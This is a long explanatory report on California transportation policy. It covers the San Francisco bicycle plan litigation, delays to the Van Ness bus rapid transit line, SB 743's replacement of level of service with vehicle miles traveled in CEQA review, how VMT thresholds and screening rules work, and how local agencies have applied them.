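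The draft review appeared two years later. It was 1,353 pages long and cost about $1 million, according to Streetsblog's *SF Responds to Bike Injunction With 1M, 1353 Page Enviro Review* (2008). The final version was about 2,200 pages. In June 2009 the planning commission certified it and adopted a statement of overriding considerations, a formal finding that the plan's benefits outweighed its unavoidable harm to traffic, transit and loading. The next day the city's transport agency approved 45 of the plan's 60 near-term projects.

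Judge Peter Busch lifted much of the injunction that November and the rest on August 6, 2010, more than four years after it began, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *Bike plan injunction is lifted* (2010). Anderson appealed. Climate Case Chart's *Anderson v. City and County of San Francisco* lists among his objections a claim that the environmental report had not properly analyzed emissions from cars idling at congested intersections. In January 2013 the appeal court upheld the report but held that the city had not adequately explained why it rejected alternatives to the plan, so the city had to do more paperwork.

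None of these rulings found that bike lanes harm the environment. The city lost in 2006 because it had not done a study, and with such a large plan it might have lost over noise or parking even without intersection grades. The grades did make the case easier to bring, and because of them the city had to list bike lanes in the finished study as a source of unavoidable harm. While the injunction blocked nearly all the improvements intended for cyclists, their number at 35 places where the city counted them rose by 15 percent in the year to August 2007 and by 24 percent in the next, about 43 percent in all.

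Small projects may have fared worse than the plan did, because nobody sued over them and few people noticed when they disappeared. Andy Thornley of the San Francisco Bicycle Coalition told Jaffe that a review could raise the cost of a bike lane from $20,000 or $40,000 to $200,000, and stretch a month or two of work into two or three years. Agencies often dropped such lanes before the review began. Thornley was campaigning against the grade, and his numbers are round, but far lower costs would be enough to make an agency with a small budget give up.

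### The Van Ness bus line

In 2003, San Francisco voters approved a sales tax measure that included a rapid bus line on Van Ness Avenue, which carries a state highway through the middle of the city. Planners originally meant to open the line in 2012, but by December 2011 the opening had been delayed to 2016. Jaffe attributes the slow environmental review partly to an intense study of how the bus lanes would affect car traffic.

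SFCTA's *Van Ness Avenue Bus Rapid Transit Project*, the final review of July 2013, drew on counts of turning cars at 91 intersections, the city's travel model and a detailed traffic simulation. It forecast that at some points the two bus lanes would carry more people than the four remaining traffic lanes combined. Intersection grades don't measure how many people a lane carries. Opponents preferred the grades, and a comment on District 5 Diary (2013) objected that three important intersections would fall from satisfactory to unsatisfactory. The supervisors unanimously approved the line two months after the review.

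Other problems then delayed the Van Ness bus rapid transit (BRT) project further. Caltrans said the planned car lanes were too narrow for its standards and pressed for 12-foot lanes. Streetsblog's *Van Ness BRT Delayed 2 More Years After Caltrans Pushes Wider Car Lanes* (2013) reported that the opening had moved to 2018. The lane-width standard was another engineering convention that favored cars, but it was separate from level of service.

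Construction began in 2016 and took nearly six years instead of the planned three. The San Francisco Civil Grand Jury's *Van Ness Avenue* (2021) attributed the delay to the choice of center lanes, which meant moving the water and sewer lines beneath them. The city had made that choice without checking what was underground, and its utility map omitted a large vault that had a manhole cover on the street. The line opened on April 1, 2022, and cut transit travel times by up to 36 percent, according to SFMTA's *Van Ness Bus Rapid Transit Final Evaluation Report*. Of the ten years of delay, the traffic study was one cause of the first four. Critics who use Van Ness to show how level of service harmed San Francisco should leave out the delay from moving the pipes.

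### Measurement or opinion?

Level of service was hard to remove partly because it looked objective. Henderson (2011), who studied its politics in San Francisco, told Jaffe that the measure had a "veneer of objectivity". Someone had to choose to grade a street by its busiest hour, to give the letter grade more weight than the seconds of delay behind it, and to count a failure forecast for 20 years ahead as a failure now. A planning commission can't see those choices in a table of letter grades. Henderson did not think the original engineers had been foolish. If everyone expects driving to keep growing, it makes sense to look for a rational way to decide where to spend limited road money.

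Tumlin, Dumbaugh and Marshall (2014) made the argument to engineers in the profession's own journal. They wrote that announcing a road has "failed" is "a call to action", because nobody who hears the word concludes that the road should stay as it is. According to Streetsblog's account of their article, the call depends on two assumptions, that delay to vehicles holds back a region's economy and that enough investment in roads could get rid of congestion. Research on induced travel gives strong grounds to doubt the second, at least for busy cities. Tumlin and his colleagues proposed checking metrics against what the public wants, and treating a metric as the wrong one if it keeps leading to recommendations for projects that people oppose.

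This is a sound criticism of calling the grade neutral, but it applies to any replacement, because choosing to count miles instead of delay is also a judgment about what matters. The three also mention that the carmaker Studebaker paid for the first endowed chair of transportation engineering at an American university. That may help explain the profession's early interests, but it isn't evidence that a delay formula gives the wrong answer.

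Engineers who defend the grade reply that a common standard made decisions predictable and open to challenge. A developer could estimate a building's effect before buying the land, and a neighbor who distrusted the result could hire another engineer to check it. A council that wanted to approve a bad project for a friend had to explain the F grade in public. Without a shared measure, each decision becomes a negotiation, which tends to favor people who know the officials. The U.S. Department of Transportation has also called the grade a useful framework, while describing agencies' efforts to move beyond it.

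The reply is right about how the standard was applied. Anderson could challenge his city government partly because the method was public and familiar. But it was far easier to dispute a number than the decision to use it. An opponent of the Van Ness line could argue over how many seconds drivers would wait at Gough and Hayes streets, but a bus passenger who thought the avenue's 16,000 daily riders should count for more could not enter that in the calculation. The standard was also not very predictable for anyone who wanted to build a bike lane, since a short traffic delay at the wrong intersection could add years to the work.

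By the 2010s, engineers no longer all supported level of service either. SSTI's *Transportation engineers question the use of common practices and metrics* (2015) describes an argument within the Institute of Transportation Engineers after a crash in Springfield, Massachusetts, killed a seven-year-old. Members disagreed about whether they had an ethical duty to provide a crosswalk there even if the usual metrics did not justify one. The following year, the institute told federal officials that their proposed performance measures mostly reflected the experience of people driving alone, according to Streetsblog's *Engineers to U.S. DOT* (2016). The institute considered this understandable for the time being because that was the data available.

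## How did reformers take it out of California's environmental law?

California took more than sixteen years to remove driver delay from its environmental reviews, from San Francisco's study of the problem in December 2003 to the statewide deadline in July 2020. Cities tried first, using the freedom CEQA gave them to set their own standards. The legislature acted, through a bill to help build a basketball arena, only after the state had committed to cutting greenhouse gases.

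### What cities could do alone

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Strategic Analysis Report on Transportation System Level of Service (LOS) Methodologies* (2003) pointed out that a city could also decide how much delay counted as a significant impact, as long as it had evidence for its threshold. San Francisco's planning department considered a project's impact significant if it pushed an intersection from LOS D or better to E or F, or from E to F. The city's planning commission had never formally adopted that threshold.

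The threshold overrode an existing exemption. State guidelines exempt new bike lanes on existing streets from environmental review, but a city can't use the exemption if a project may cause significant harm, and in San Francisco a poor enough level-of-service grade counted as significant harm. The study therefore advised against exempting more kinds of projects without also changing the threshold.

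The study proposed a priority network instead. On streets meant mainly for buses or bicycles, the city would accept longer car delays before calling them an environmental impact. But under CEQA, a street's threshold has to stay the same from one project to the next, so a looser standard intended for a bus lane would also help the developer of an office tower on the same street. The study suggested adding grades of G and H below F so that the city could keep asking such developers for mitigation. It also recommended testing easily reversed changes, such as painted lanes, and measuring traffic for about six months before deciding whether they needed a full review. San Francisco had already done this with bike lanes on Fell and Valencia streets.

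Other cities, including Roseville, San Jose and Walnut Creek, had loosened the required grade to allow more delay downtown, where they wanted transit and new buildings. A 2002 state law let cities create "infill opportunity zones" near transit, where the minimum grades in county congestion programs did not apply. Projects in those zones still needed CEQA review, and cities could not create new zones after 2009. Outside California, New York avoided the problem by introducing new street designs as pilot projects, according to Streetsblog USA's *The Beginning of the End for Level of Service?*

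These efforts helped some downtowns but left each city to defend its own standard in court. They were also slow. The 2003 study recommended giving a working group a year to settle on new methods, and San Francisco was still preparing a replacement in 2011.

State officials had less freedom than the cities. The Governor's Office of Planning and Research (OPR) drafts the CEQA guidelines, and the Natural Resources Agency adopts them. Calfee, who worked on the change at OPR, writes in *California Modernizes Transportation Impacts Analysis Under CEQA* (2014) that local governments, developers and environmentalists had asked OPR for years to move reviews away from congestion. In 2009 the Natural Resources Agency rewrote the guidelines' checklist to allow a wider range of measures, but Calfee writes that the law at the time did not let it remove level of service altogether. In 1990 the legislature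 had linked CEQA to the county congestion programs and their minimum grades, and only the legislature could undo that.

### A goal the grade worked against

By then the state had its own reason to want the change. AB 32, passed in 2006, required California to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2020, about 15 percent below what the state otherwise expected. According to Calfee, driving produced 36 percent of those emissions. SB 375, passed in 2008, required each regional planning organization to show how its housing, land use and transportation plans would help meet a regional emissions target. It also relaxed some CEQA requirements for housing that fit those plans.

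Neither law ended the use of level of service in environmental review, but together they exposed a contradiction between the state's new goal of reducing driving and its environmental reviews, which treated slower traffic as harm and street widening as mitigation. Reformers could point out this contradiction to legislators with no particular interest in bicycles.

The California Legislature eventually adopted the argument. In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 743* (2013), lawmakers cited SB 375 as a commitment to reducing vehicle miles traveled, noted that CEQA studies typically looked at traffic delay, and concluded that the state needed methods better suited to its climate goals. Legislators write such findings partly to justify a bill, so the findings don't prove what persuaded each member, but they are firmer evidence than campaigners' recollections.

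### The arena bill

State Senator Michael Rubio tried to rewrite CEQA at the end of the 2012 session. Senate leader Darrell Steinberg held up Rubio's bill and promised to return with one that would go through a full public process. The Assembly Committee on Local Government's *Bill Analysis* (2013) describes the resulting bill, SB 731, as the product of expert working groups that the two senators convened that fall.

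SB 731 covered much more than traffic. It would also have changed the orders courts issue in CEQA cases and required a study of how rising rents displace residents. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 in May 2013, according to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2013). By September, building unions, bicycle coalitions and some environmental groups supported it, while the Los Angeles chamber of commerce and associations of cities, counties and school districts opposed it. The Assembly Committee on Natural Resources' *Bill Analysis* (2013) lists these positions on the bill as a whole, so we can't tell from them who wanted to keep level of service. Steinberg said on September 11 that there was "nearly uniform consensus that LOS has to go", according to *How Did Sustainable Communities Fare* (2013) by NRDC, an environmental group that had campaigned for the bill.

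On the same day, Steinberg met Governor Jerry Brown and withdrew SB 731. Brown had reportedly pressed Steinberg to back only one CEQA bill that year, according to *Steinberg Drops Statewide CEQA Reform Bill SB 731* (Coon, 2013). Steinberg chose SB 743, which was meant to speed up construction of a downtown arena for the Sacramento Kings, his home city's basketball team. According to Ewers's *CEQA Roundup*, he told the *Sacramento Bee* that he would add a provision, "at the governor's request", letting OPR develop a traffic measure based on vehicle miles traveled. The legislature passed the bill on September 12, and Brown signed it on September 27.

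The new law required courts to resolve lawsuits over the arena within 270 days where feasible. Courts could stop construction only for an imminent threat to public health or safety, or to protect unforeseen important artifacts or natural features. In return, the arena had to offset the greenhouse gases from its visitors' car trips and keep the miles driven per visitor to basketball games at least 15 percent below a baseline.

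Thirteen groups, including the Sierra Club, signed a letter condemning the last-minute switch, according to Streetsblog San Francisco's *New "Kings Arena" CEQA Bill Would Still Nix LOS* (2013). Groups representing poorer neighborhoods had supported SB 731 partly because it addressed displacement, which the arena bill did not. NRDC also criticized the rushed process but welcomed the traffic provisions.

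SB 731 was the larger bill, but by the end it was weaker on driver delay than the arena bill. According to committee analyses from that September, the last versions of SB 731 would have stopped counting delay as an impact only within half a mile of a major transit stop, and would have let OPR offer other measures elsewhere. The arena bill's clause, which became law, covers the whole state apart from any places the guidelines name as exceptions. Streetsblog San Francisco and SSTI both reported, however, that SB 731 would have ended level of service across the state and that the arena bill was weaker.

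### What the law did

SB 743 required OPR to write criteria to replace level of service for judging transportation impacts near transit. The criteria had to promote lower greenhouse gas emissions, networks for several ways of traveling, and a mix of land uses. Lawmakers suggested measuring total miles driven, miles driven per person, the number of car trips, or the rate at which projects generate trips, but OPR could recommend something else. Away from transit, OPR could adopt a new measure or keep level of service.

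The law provided that driver delay "shall not be considered a significant impact on the environment" once the state certified the new guidelines. Until then, the old rule stayed in force. Legislators therefore didn't have to agree on a formula in the last days of a session, and no city had to review projects without an established measure of traffic. The disadvantage was that the main change had to wait for OPR and the Natural Resources Agency to finish their work, so a bike lane proposed in 2014 could still run into the same trouble as one proposed in 2004.

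Parking was simpler to remove because it needed no replacement metric. The law itself stopped counting parking shortages as an environmental impact for homes and workplaces on infill sites near transit. San Francisco had taken that position for years because it considered hunting for a parking space a social inconvenience.

Agencies still had to study a project's effects on air quality, noise and safety. Cities could still enforce their general plans, zoning and conditions of approval. A city that had promised a grade of D at every intersection could keep requiring it, as long as it did not treat a failure to meet that standard as an environmental impact. The law also let cities create infill opportunity zones again, with no expiry date.

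### Five years of drafting

OPR issued a preliminary comparison of possible metrics in December 2013. It missed the July 1, 2014 legal deadline for a draft, as California Planning & Development Report's *A longer wait for OPR's transportation impact proposal* (2014) noted. The draft came out that August and proposed vehicle miles traveled as the new metric.

Local officials worried about extra work, projects already under way, and general plans that still required level of service, according to Streetsblog San Francisco's *Replacing LOS*. A business group, the Regional Economic Association Leaders of California, called the draft's suggested mitigation "radical". The suggestions included affordable housing near transit, parking limits, and road charges. OPR's staff replied that these were only examples and that local agencies would decide which to use. CalBike, which supported the proposal,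 warned cyclists in *Stop caring about auto congestion in environmental analysis, says OPR* (2014) that pushback from local leaders could weaken it, and urged them to write in.

The U.S. Department of Transportation reported that the Governor's Office of Planning and Research (OPR) held about 150 meetings with more than 100 groups while it developed the proposal. The groups included city staff, travel modelers, and a representative of the Institute of Transportation Engineers. OPR's *CEQA* (2020) later gave a total of more than 250 meetings over seven years. These counts don't show how much any objection changed the proposal's text.

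In a revised draft released in January 2016, the Governor's Office of Planning and Research (OPR, 2016) argued that the new measure would make urban housing, transit and bike lanes easier to build, and that CEQA would stop requiring expensive road capacity. OPR sent its final version to the Natural Resources Agency in November 2017.

The California Natural Resources Agency considered two narrower rules. One would have kept level of service for projects far from transit. The agency rejected this option in its *Final Statement of Reasons for Regulatory Action* (2018) because using two methods in one state would confuse people and invite lawsuits. The other would have applied the new measure to buildings but not to transportation projects, which would have left bus and bike lanes under the old test. The agency expected the full rule to make traffic studies simpler and cheaper, and acknowledged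 that the consultants who write them might earn less.

### What the objectors got

OPR's staff reassured worried officials by pointing to the local powers that SB 743 had left in place. Calfee told them that a city could still require mitigation through its planning process. These powers also limited what the reform could achieve, because a developer might avoid a delay study in one part of an application but have to pay for one in another.

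Highway builders won a more important concession. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the earlier proposal would have judged a road widening by how much extra driving it caused. The final rule lets agencies choose which measure to use for projects that add road capacity. The Natural Resources Agency explained that methods for estimating the extra driving were still developing, and the dispute over elasticities shows that they were. But Streetsblog San Francisco's *At Last, New Rules Are Final* (2019) called this a weakening "where the change is most needed".

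The concession had limits. Agencies still had to analyze greenhouse gases and other pollution from a new road, which is hard without estimating how much people will drive on it. Streetsblog San Francisco also thought that OPR's accompanying technical advice partly made up for the weaker rule.

Agencies also got six more months to comply. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, a January 2018 version of the rule would have applied statewide from January 1, 2020. The Natural Resources Agency certified the final rule in December 2018 with a deadline of July 1, 2020. This grace period fit poorly with SB 743, under which delay stopped being an environmental impact as soon as the state certified the guidelines. The agency nevertheless said that cities that weren't ready would keep measuring congestion until 2020.

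### The agencies that moved early

Pasadena and San Francisco switched before the state required it, but cities that switched before December 2018 did not yet have the new statute's protection. According to SSTI, a paper by Fred Dock, who had recently retired as Pasadena's transportation director, supports the view that the switch made traffic studies and mitigation cheaper. Dock was describing his own department's change, but SSTI also mentions academic research that reached the same conclusion.

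Los Angeles took longer. In 2013 Jay Kim, a traffic engineer for the city, told NRDC that adding road capacity could not solve congestion in its densest areas and that his department was already looking into other measures. In June 2019 the Los Angeles Department of Transportation (2019) reported to the city that using vehicle miles traveled as the metric supported the state's climate goals and discouraged sprawl.

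Caltrans mattered more than any one city because it comments on local projects that may affect state highways. Cities usually followed its advice on mitigation, which had mostly relied on level of service and road improvements. In September 2016 Caltrans told its reviewers to focus on how much driving a project would cause and to suggest extra road capacity only sparingly. It trained planners, engineers and modelers in person and asked them to write about "transportation" impacts instead of "traffic" impacts. Reviewers could still point out poor level-of-service grades on state highways, as long as the remedies they requested minimized new driving.

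Those instructions covered other people's projects, but in September 2020 Caltrans issued guidance that made reducing total driving the focus of environmental review for its own highway projects as well (Caltrans 2020). The department, which builds the state's largest roads, thus chose not to use much of the discretion the 2018 rule had left it.

### Which moves mattered most?

The climate laws probably made the largest difference. They gave the state a goal that it could not easily pursue while its own reviews penalized bus lanes and infill housing, and the legislature wrote that goal into the criteria for the new metric. Better evidence of the grade's faults was not enough by itself. San Francisco had set out most of the case against the grade by 2003, and the state still used it ten years later. It is less clear whether the bill would have passed without the climate laws, since high housing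 costs and the bicycle plan lawsuit also gave people reasons to dislike the old rule.

The next most important factor was OPR's willingness to do the work. The legislature could leave the choice of metric to OPR because the office already wanted to replace level of service. California Planning & Development Report, a trade publication, inferred that Brown and Steinberg had discussed this when they met. That may well be right, but the meeting was private, and outsiders know of it only through unnamed insiders, Steinberg's remarks to a newspaper, and people who had taken sides on the bill.

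The arena explains when the traffic provisions passed better than it explains what they contained. They were already in SB 731, which had cleared another committee by 5 votes to 1 the day before Steinberg dropped it. He could have brought that bill back in 2014, but by then fights over the rest of it might have defeated the traffic provisions. Moving them into a bill that the governor wanted to sign, with a deadline set by the basketball league, separated them from those fights.

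Cities could keep level of service in their own plans, which probably reduced the opposition too, although local officials kept objecting after OPR pointed out that they had this option. The U.S. Department of Transportation reported broad support for the change, but it was relaying the view of OPR's staff.

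## How was vehicle miles traveled chosen, and how is it applied?

Three months after Governor Brown signed SB 743, the Governor's Office of Planning and Research (OPR) compared six possible replacements for level of service in its *Preliminary Evaluation of Alternative Methods of Transportation Analysis* (2013). Its criteria were the three goals the law had set for the new metric and seven that OPR added: environmental benefit, public cost, equity, health, simplicity, consistency with other state policies, and access to destinations.

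| Option | What it counts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle miles traveled (VMT), in total or per person | Distance people drive to and from a project | Needs trip lengths as well as the number of trips |
| Automobile trips generated | Number of car trips | Ignores distance |
| Multimodal level of service | Separate A to F grades for drivers, bus passengers, pedestrians and cyclists | Harder to calculate than the old grade; may raise the cost of infill |
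| Fuel use | Fuel burned on trips to and from a project | Needs traffic simulation; thresholds must change as cars improve |
| Vehicle hours traveled | Time cars spend on those trips | Wider roads can lower it for a while |
| Location | Whether a site is central or near transit | Projects elsewhere still need a metric |

Counting trips was the easiest option because most of the others start with that count. But a trip count leaves out a project's location within its region, which OPR considered the most important influence on how much people drive. If residents of the infill and outlying apartments in the earlier example took the same number of car trips, the two projects would get equal scores no matter how far the outlying residents drove.

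Multimodal level of service would have kept the letter grades and some of the problems of traffic level of service. Under the *Highway Capacity Manual*'s method, a city that removed car lanes from a street with bike lanes could get a worse grade even if cyclists were better off. Infill developers might also have had to pay for more improvements than developers building on empty land, because the streets around infill sites already served more kinds of travelers.

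Fuel use and hours of travel were more similar to VMT, since both rise with the length of a trip. But both can also fall when traffic speeds up, so developers could have kept offering wider roads as mitigation. That wouldn't work with VMT, because widening a road doesn't shorten the distance between a house and an office.

VMT was also simpler to estimate than delay. For a level of service study, analysts have to predict how many trips a project will add, guess which routes drivers will take, count existing traffic at each intersection and simulate the result. To estimate VMT, they need only the number of trips and their length. The Governor's Office of Planning and Research predicted in its *Revised Proposal on Updates to the CEQA Guidelines on Evaluating Transportation Impacts* (2016) that traffic studies would take days instead of weeks.

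According to the Governor's Office of Planning and Research's *Updating Transportation Impacts Analysis in the CEQA Guidelines* (2014), many analysts already used vehicle miles traveled in long-range plans and in studies of greenhouse gases and energy. Regional agencies kept travel models partly because air quality rules required them. The metric was also directly linked to pollution, since each mile driven in a Californian car or light truck released about 2.8 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.27 grams of nitrogen oxides, as well as carbon dioxide.

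OPR chose its preferred metric by reasoning about how each option worked. It did not calculate all six for a sample of real projects, which would have shown how often they disagreed. The case against trip counts and hours is still strong because it follows from what they count. A bigger gap in the comparison is that none of the six options measured access to destinations, which OPR called the fundamental purpose of a transportation network.

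### Calculating miles per resident

Four vehicles that each travel ten miles produce 40 vehicle miles, to borrow the example in *Senate Bill (SB) 743 Implementation in Sonoma County* (2020). For housing, analysts divide the total by the number of residents:

VMT per resident = homes × car trips per home × miles per trip ÷ residents

OPR's 2014 draft estimated how much residents would drive in an example subdivision of 100 houses on five-acre lots. At 9.52 trips per house each day and 10 miles per trip, they would drive 9,520 miles a day, or 35.4 miles per resident with 2.69 people in each house. OPR used California's average trip length of 10 miles, although it had described a place where people live unusually far from jobs and shops. At 15 miles per trip, the estimate would be 53.1 miles per resident.

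Dividing by residents keeps a building from failing just because it is large. The infill project's 200 residents would drive 2,400 miles a day at 12 miles each. In a building for 1,000 people, residents driving at the same rate would total 12,000 miles a day, but the building would get the same score. Scoring them equally makes sense if the residents would otherwise live elsewhere in the region and drive at least as much.

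For offices, the measure is miles per employee. For shops, OPR recommends estimating the change in total driving across the area, because a new shop mostly draws customers from other shops. A grocery store in a neighborhood without one can reduce driving, while a store larger than 50,000 square feet may attract people from much farther away.

Analysts also have to decide which miles to count toward a home. Suppose a woman drives 2 miles from home to a coffee shop and 6 miles on to work. At lunch she drives a mile to a sandwich shop and a mile back. She drives 8 miles home and later makes a 6-mile round trip to a store. A trip-based count includes only the trips that start or end at home, which total 16 miles. A tour-based count includes all her driving that day, which totals 24 miles. Either method can work, but comparing a trip-based estimate for a new building with a tour-based regional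 average would, in this example, understate the building's miles by a third.

### Why 15 percent?

In 2014 OPR proposed the regional average as the threshold for a significant impact. It reasoned that most people meet their daily needs within a region, and that regional agencies already had the data. Some commenters objected that an average would encourage only marginal improvement. OPR agreed, and in 2016 it lowered the threshold to 15 percent below the average, roughly matching the emissions targets for the largest regions.

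*Technical Advisory on Evaluating Transportation Impacts in CEQA* (2018), from the Governor's Office of Planning and Research (OPR), kept the 15 percent figure but gave a different reason for it. The California Air Resources Board had calculated that for the state to meet its 2030 and 2050 climate goals, each person would have to drive 16.8 percent less than existing levels, counting only cars and light trucks, or 14.3 percent less, counting all vehicles. OPR also judged that projects in many kinds of places could achieve a 15 percent reduction. The 15 percent figure came before this calculation, so it was probably a compromise between what the climate goals required and what developers could manage.

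New development alone can't achieve the whole reduction, as OPR acknowledged. If 5 percent of a region's residents lived in new homes and drove 17 miles a day, while everyone else still drove 20, the regional average would fall only to 19.85 miles.

The advisory is not binding, so a city or county can choose another threshold if it has substantial evidence for it, meaning facts and reasonable inferences from them. San Bernardino County's transportation agency (SBCTA) gave its cities four choices in its *City Decisions Checklist* (2021): 15 percent below existing driving, 14.3 percent below, any amount below, or below the level forecast for when the area is built out under its general plan. If existing driving averages 20 miles per resident, a project at 18 would fail under the first two and pass under the third.

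### Which projects can skip the study?

OPR suggested four screening rules that let agencies presume a project's impact is not significant:

- The project generates fewer than 110 car trips a day.
- It is housing or offices in an area where people already drive less than the threshold, and its design is similar to what is there.
- It is within half a mile of a major transit stop, such as a rail station, or of a stop on a bus route that runs at least every 15 minutes at peak times.
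- It consists entirely of affordable housing on an infill site.

The transit rule has exceptions. A building may still need a study if it has more parking than the city requires, or if it replaces affordable homes with a smaller number of expensive ones. The people who lose their homes may then drive much farther.

The figure of 110 trips came from an existing CEQA exemption for building additions of up to 10,000 square feet. An office addition of that size generates 110 to 124 trips. At 9.52 trips per detached house, the rule exempts 11 houses but not 12, regardless of how far their residents drive.

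In *Cleveland National Forest Foundation v. County of San Diego* (2025), the California Court of Appeal ruled against two of the county's screening rules. The rules exempted projects in areas the county classed as infill and any project below 110 trips. By one measure, county residents drove an average of 21.85 miles a day, which put the threshold at 18.57 miles. The county's own maps showed that people in the infill areas generally drove more than the county average. The court held that infill could still have a significant impact even if it was better than building elsewhere. It also rejected the 110-trip rule because the county had no evidence that the rule suited local conditions and could not rely on OPR's recommendation alone.

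The state supreme court declined to review the case, and the county removed both rules in January 2026, according to the San Diego County Board of Supervisors' *Resolution to Revise the Transportation Study Guide for Vehicle Miles Traveled* (2026). County staff said most pending projects could proceed under a separate exemption for projects that fit the general plan. But under the ruling, a county that adopts the state's recommended method can still lose in court if it has not gathered its own evidence. SB 743 therefore removed less of the legal risk of changing metrics than one might expect from a single statewide rule.

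### The two apartment projects again

Suppose the average resident of the region drives 20 miles a day. The threshold is 0.85 × 20 = 17, and the results for the two invented projects reverse:

| Project | Delay added (seconds) | Level of service result | Miles per resident | VMT result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infill | 2 | Fails | 12 | Passes |
| Outlying | 4 | Passes | 30 | Fails |

The result depends heavily on which average the agency uses. OPR's advisory lets agencies compare housing with either the regional average or the city's. Suppose the infill project is in a dense city where people drive an average of 14 miles a day, and the outlying project is in a town where they average 36.

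| Average used | Miles per resident | Threshold | Infill project (12) | Outlying project (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 20 | 17.0 | Passes | Fails |
| Dense city | 14 | 11.9 | Fails | Fails |
| Outlying town | 36 | 30.6 | Passes | Passes |

If each place used its own average, the infill project would fail and the outlying one would pass, as they did under level of service. OPR tried to limit this by advising that housing measured against a city average should not exceed the number of homes the regional plan assigns to that city. The infill project might also pass under the transit rule. Even so, the choice of average can undo the reform even if no one goes back to measuring delay.

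Under the regional threshold, the outlying developer would have to cut driving by 13 miles per resident, or 43 percent. The usual mitigation includes transit passes, bicycle parking, car-sharing, fewer parking spaces, and charging for parking separately from rent. A cut that large would be very hard to achieve at the edge of town with transit passes and bicycle parking. The developer can also add shops or affordable homes, or pay for reductions elsewhere, in some cases through the Governor's Office of Land Use and Climate Innovation's *New Assembly Bill (AB) 130 Statewide Vehicle Miles Traveled (VMT) Mitigation Program* (2026). If no feasible mitigation is sufficient to meet the threshold, the city can still approve the project by finding that its benefits outweigh the harm, as San Francisco did with its bicycle plan.

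### Who pays for living far out?

Rural governments objected early that their residents had no choice but to drive. The City of Los Altos describes an "urban-rural divide" over the metric, which arose because some ways of measuring VMT could have forced a full environmental impact report for almost any rural development. OPR responded by letting agencies set their own thresholds. For rural areas outside the large planning regions, it recommends deciding case by case. It notes that homes clustered around a small town's main street can involve much less driving than isolated ones.

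Those allowances address the rural objection better than the one about cheap housing. Families often move to the edge of a region because they can't afford to live closer in. If mitigation raises house prices there, some of them will pay more without getting a shorter commute. The affordable housing rule covers only entirely affordable projects on infill sites, so it doesn't help people buying ordinary inexpensive houses on the outskirts. A looser threshold would help those buyers, but it would also allow the long-distance driving that the law was meant to reduce. Building more homes in central areas would ease this conflict, but a traffic metric can do only a little to bring that about.

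### Can the estimates be trusted?

Agencies estimate VMT with models, and they have many to choose from. *Review and Assessment of Existing Planning/Travel Demand Tools for SB 743* (Milam and Pack, 2021) identified three travel forecasting models and 11 simpler planning tools for San Bernardino County alone. It also cited a state requirement that agencies use comparable methods for the threshold, the project and the mitigation, which narrows the choice.

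That requirement cancels some errors. If a model overstates everyone's driving by 10 percent, the infill project rises from 12 to 13.2 miles and the threshold from 17 to 18.7, so the project still passes. Errors that affect some places more than others don't cancel. The Victoria Transport Policy Institute's *Transport Model Improvements* (2019) argues that common models undervalue alternatives to driving. Such a model would tend to overstate driving from a building beside a busy bus route, which could make the project fail.

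The assumed household size can also change the result. In OPR's subdivision, raising it from 2.69 to 3.2 people lowers VMT per resident from 35.4 miles to about 29.8, although the cars travel just as far. OPR asks agencies to document their assumptions, so opponents can at least find them. Level of service also depends on assumptions like these, and calculating it involves more steps where errors can occur. But for a project close to the threshold, a VMT estimate is too uncertain to distinguish 16.9 miles from 17.1.

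### What if the cars are clean?

In its 2013 comparison, OPR warned that zero-emission cars could eventually make fuel use irrelevant as a metric. These cars also weaken the link between miles and emissions. If the average car emitted half as much per mile, the outlying project's 30 miles would release as much carbon as 15 miles do now, less than the 17 miles that currently pass.

In the 2018 advisory, OPR replied that California could not meet its climate goals through cleaner cars and fuels alone. The Air Resources Board had found that emissions from car travel per person were rising despite better fuel efficiency. The climate goals also become stricter over time, so halving emissions per mile would not necessarily justify the same amount of driving. More driving also means more crashes and more collisions with wildlife, and the spread-out development that goes with it takes up farmland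 and increases flood risk.

These are good reasons to keep counting miles, but they don't all support the same threshold. OPR used greenhouse gases to justify 15 percent. If most cars stop emitting them, the state will need a new calculation based on crashes, land or some other harm, which may produce a different threshold.

### Measuring access instead

VMT is still a proxy. It captures some of the benefit of nearby shops, because people who can walk to them drive less, but it can't distinguish car trips that people don't need from trips they have to give up. One person might drive only 12 miles a day because her doctor and grocery store are within walking distance, while another has the same VMT because he can't afford the fuel to visit a doctor.

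An access measure counts what people can reach. The simplest version adds up the jobs, shops or clinics within a set travel time, such as 30 minutes by bus. Suppose a neighborhood has 10,000 jobs 10 minutes away, 40,000 jobs 29 minutes away and 100,000 jobs 31 minutes away. Its score is 50,000. If a bus lane cuts the 31-minute trip to 29 minutes, the score triples to 150,000, even though passengers save only two minutes.

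A weighted version avoids this jump by counting distant jobs for less:

Access = jobs₁ × w(t₁) + jobs₂ × w(t₂) + jobs₃ × w(t₃)

Here t is the travel time to each group of jobs, and w(t) is a weight that falls as t rises. If the weight halves with every 15 minutes, the neighborhood scores about 40,600 before the bus lane and 43,000 after it, a 6 percent increase. This increase seems closer to what the passengers gained, but a planning commission would find the weighted score harder to explain to the public. Someone also has to choose how quickly the weight falls, which destinations count, and how to combine access by car, by bus and on foot.

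The Governor's Office of Planning and Research already directs agencies to a federal database that maps access, so finding data is less of an obstacle than deciding whether to count driving. Because faster roads bring more jobs within reach by car, an access score that includes driving can favor a highway that increases emissions, at least until induced travel slows the traffic again. Leaving out driving would avoid this but would ignore how most people in outlying areas get to work.

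Access also fits poorly into environmental review. CEQA covers physical changes to the environment and generally leaves out social and economic effects, so a shortage of jobs near a new building would not normally count as an impact. A city could more easily use access in its general plan, when it decides where homes, shops and bus routes should go before any developer applies to build.

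## Did practice change after the law did?

Most California cities and counties have adopted vehicle miles traveled for environmental review, as the law requires. They have been slower to drop driver delay from their own planning, and still use it to grade intersections when they decide whether to permit a project. A developer who used to pay for one traffic study may now pay for two.

### What planning directors reported

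Barbour, Volker and Kaeppelin (2024), in *Can We Align VMT and LOS Analysis and Mitigation?*, surveyed the planning directors of California's 539 cities and counties in spring 2024, nearly four years after the deadline to switch. They received 94 replies (17 percent), from 76 cities and 18 counties. Eighty-three percent of respondents said they still required level of service (LOS) analysis of individual projects, outside CEQA.

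That is about what cities had planned. In surveys before the July 2020 deadline, most local governments said they meant to keep the grade, including four-fifths of cities in a 2019 survey. The two samples differ, so they can't show a small change, but they don't suggest that cities gave up the grade after some practice with its replacement.

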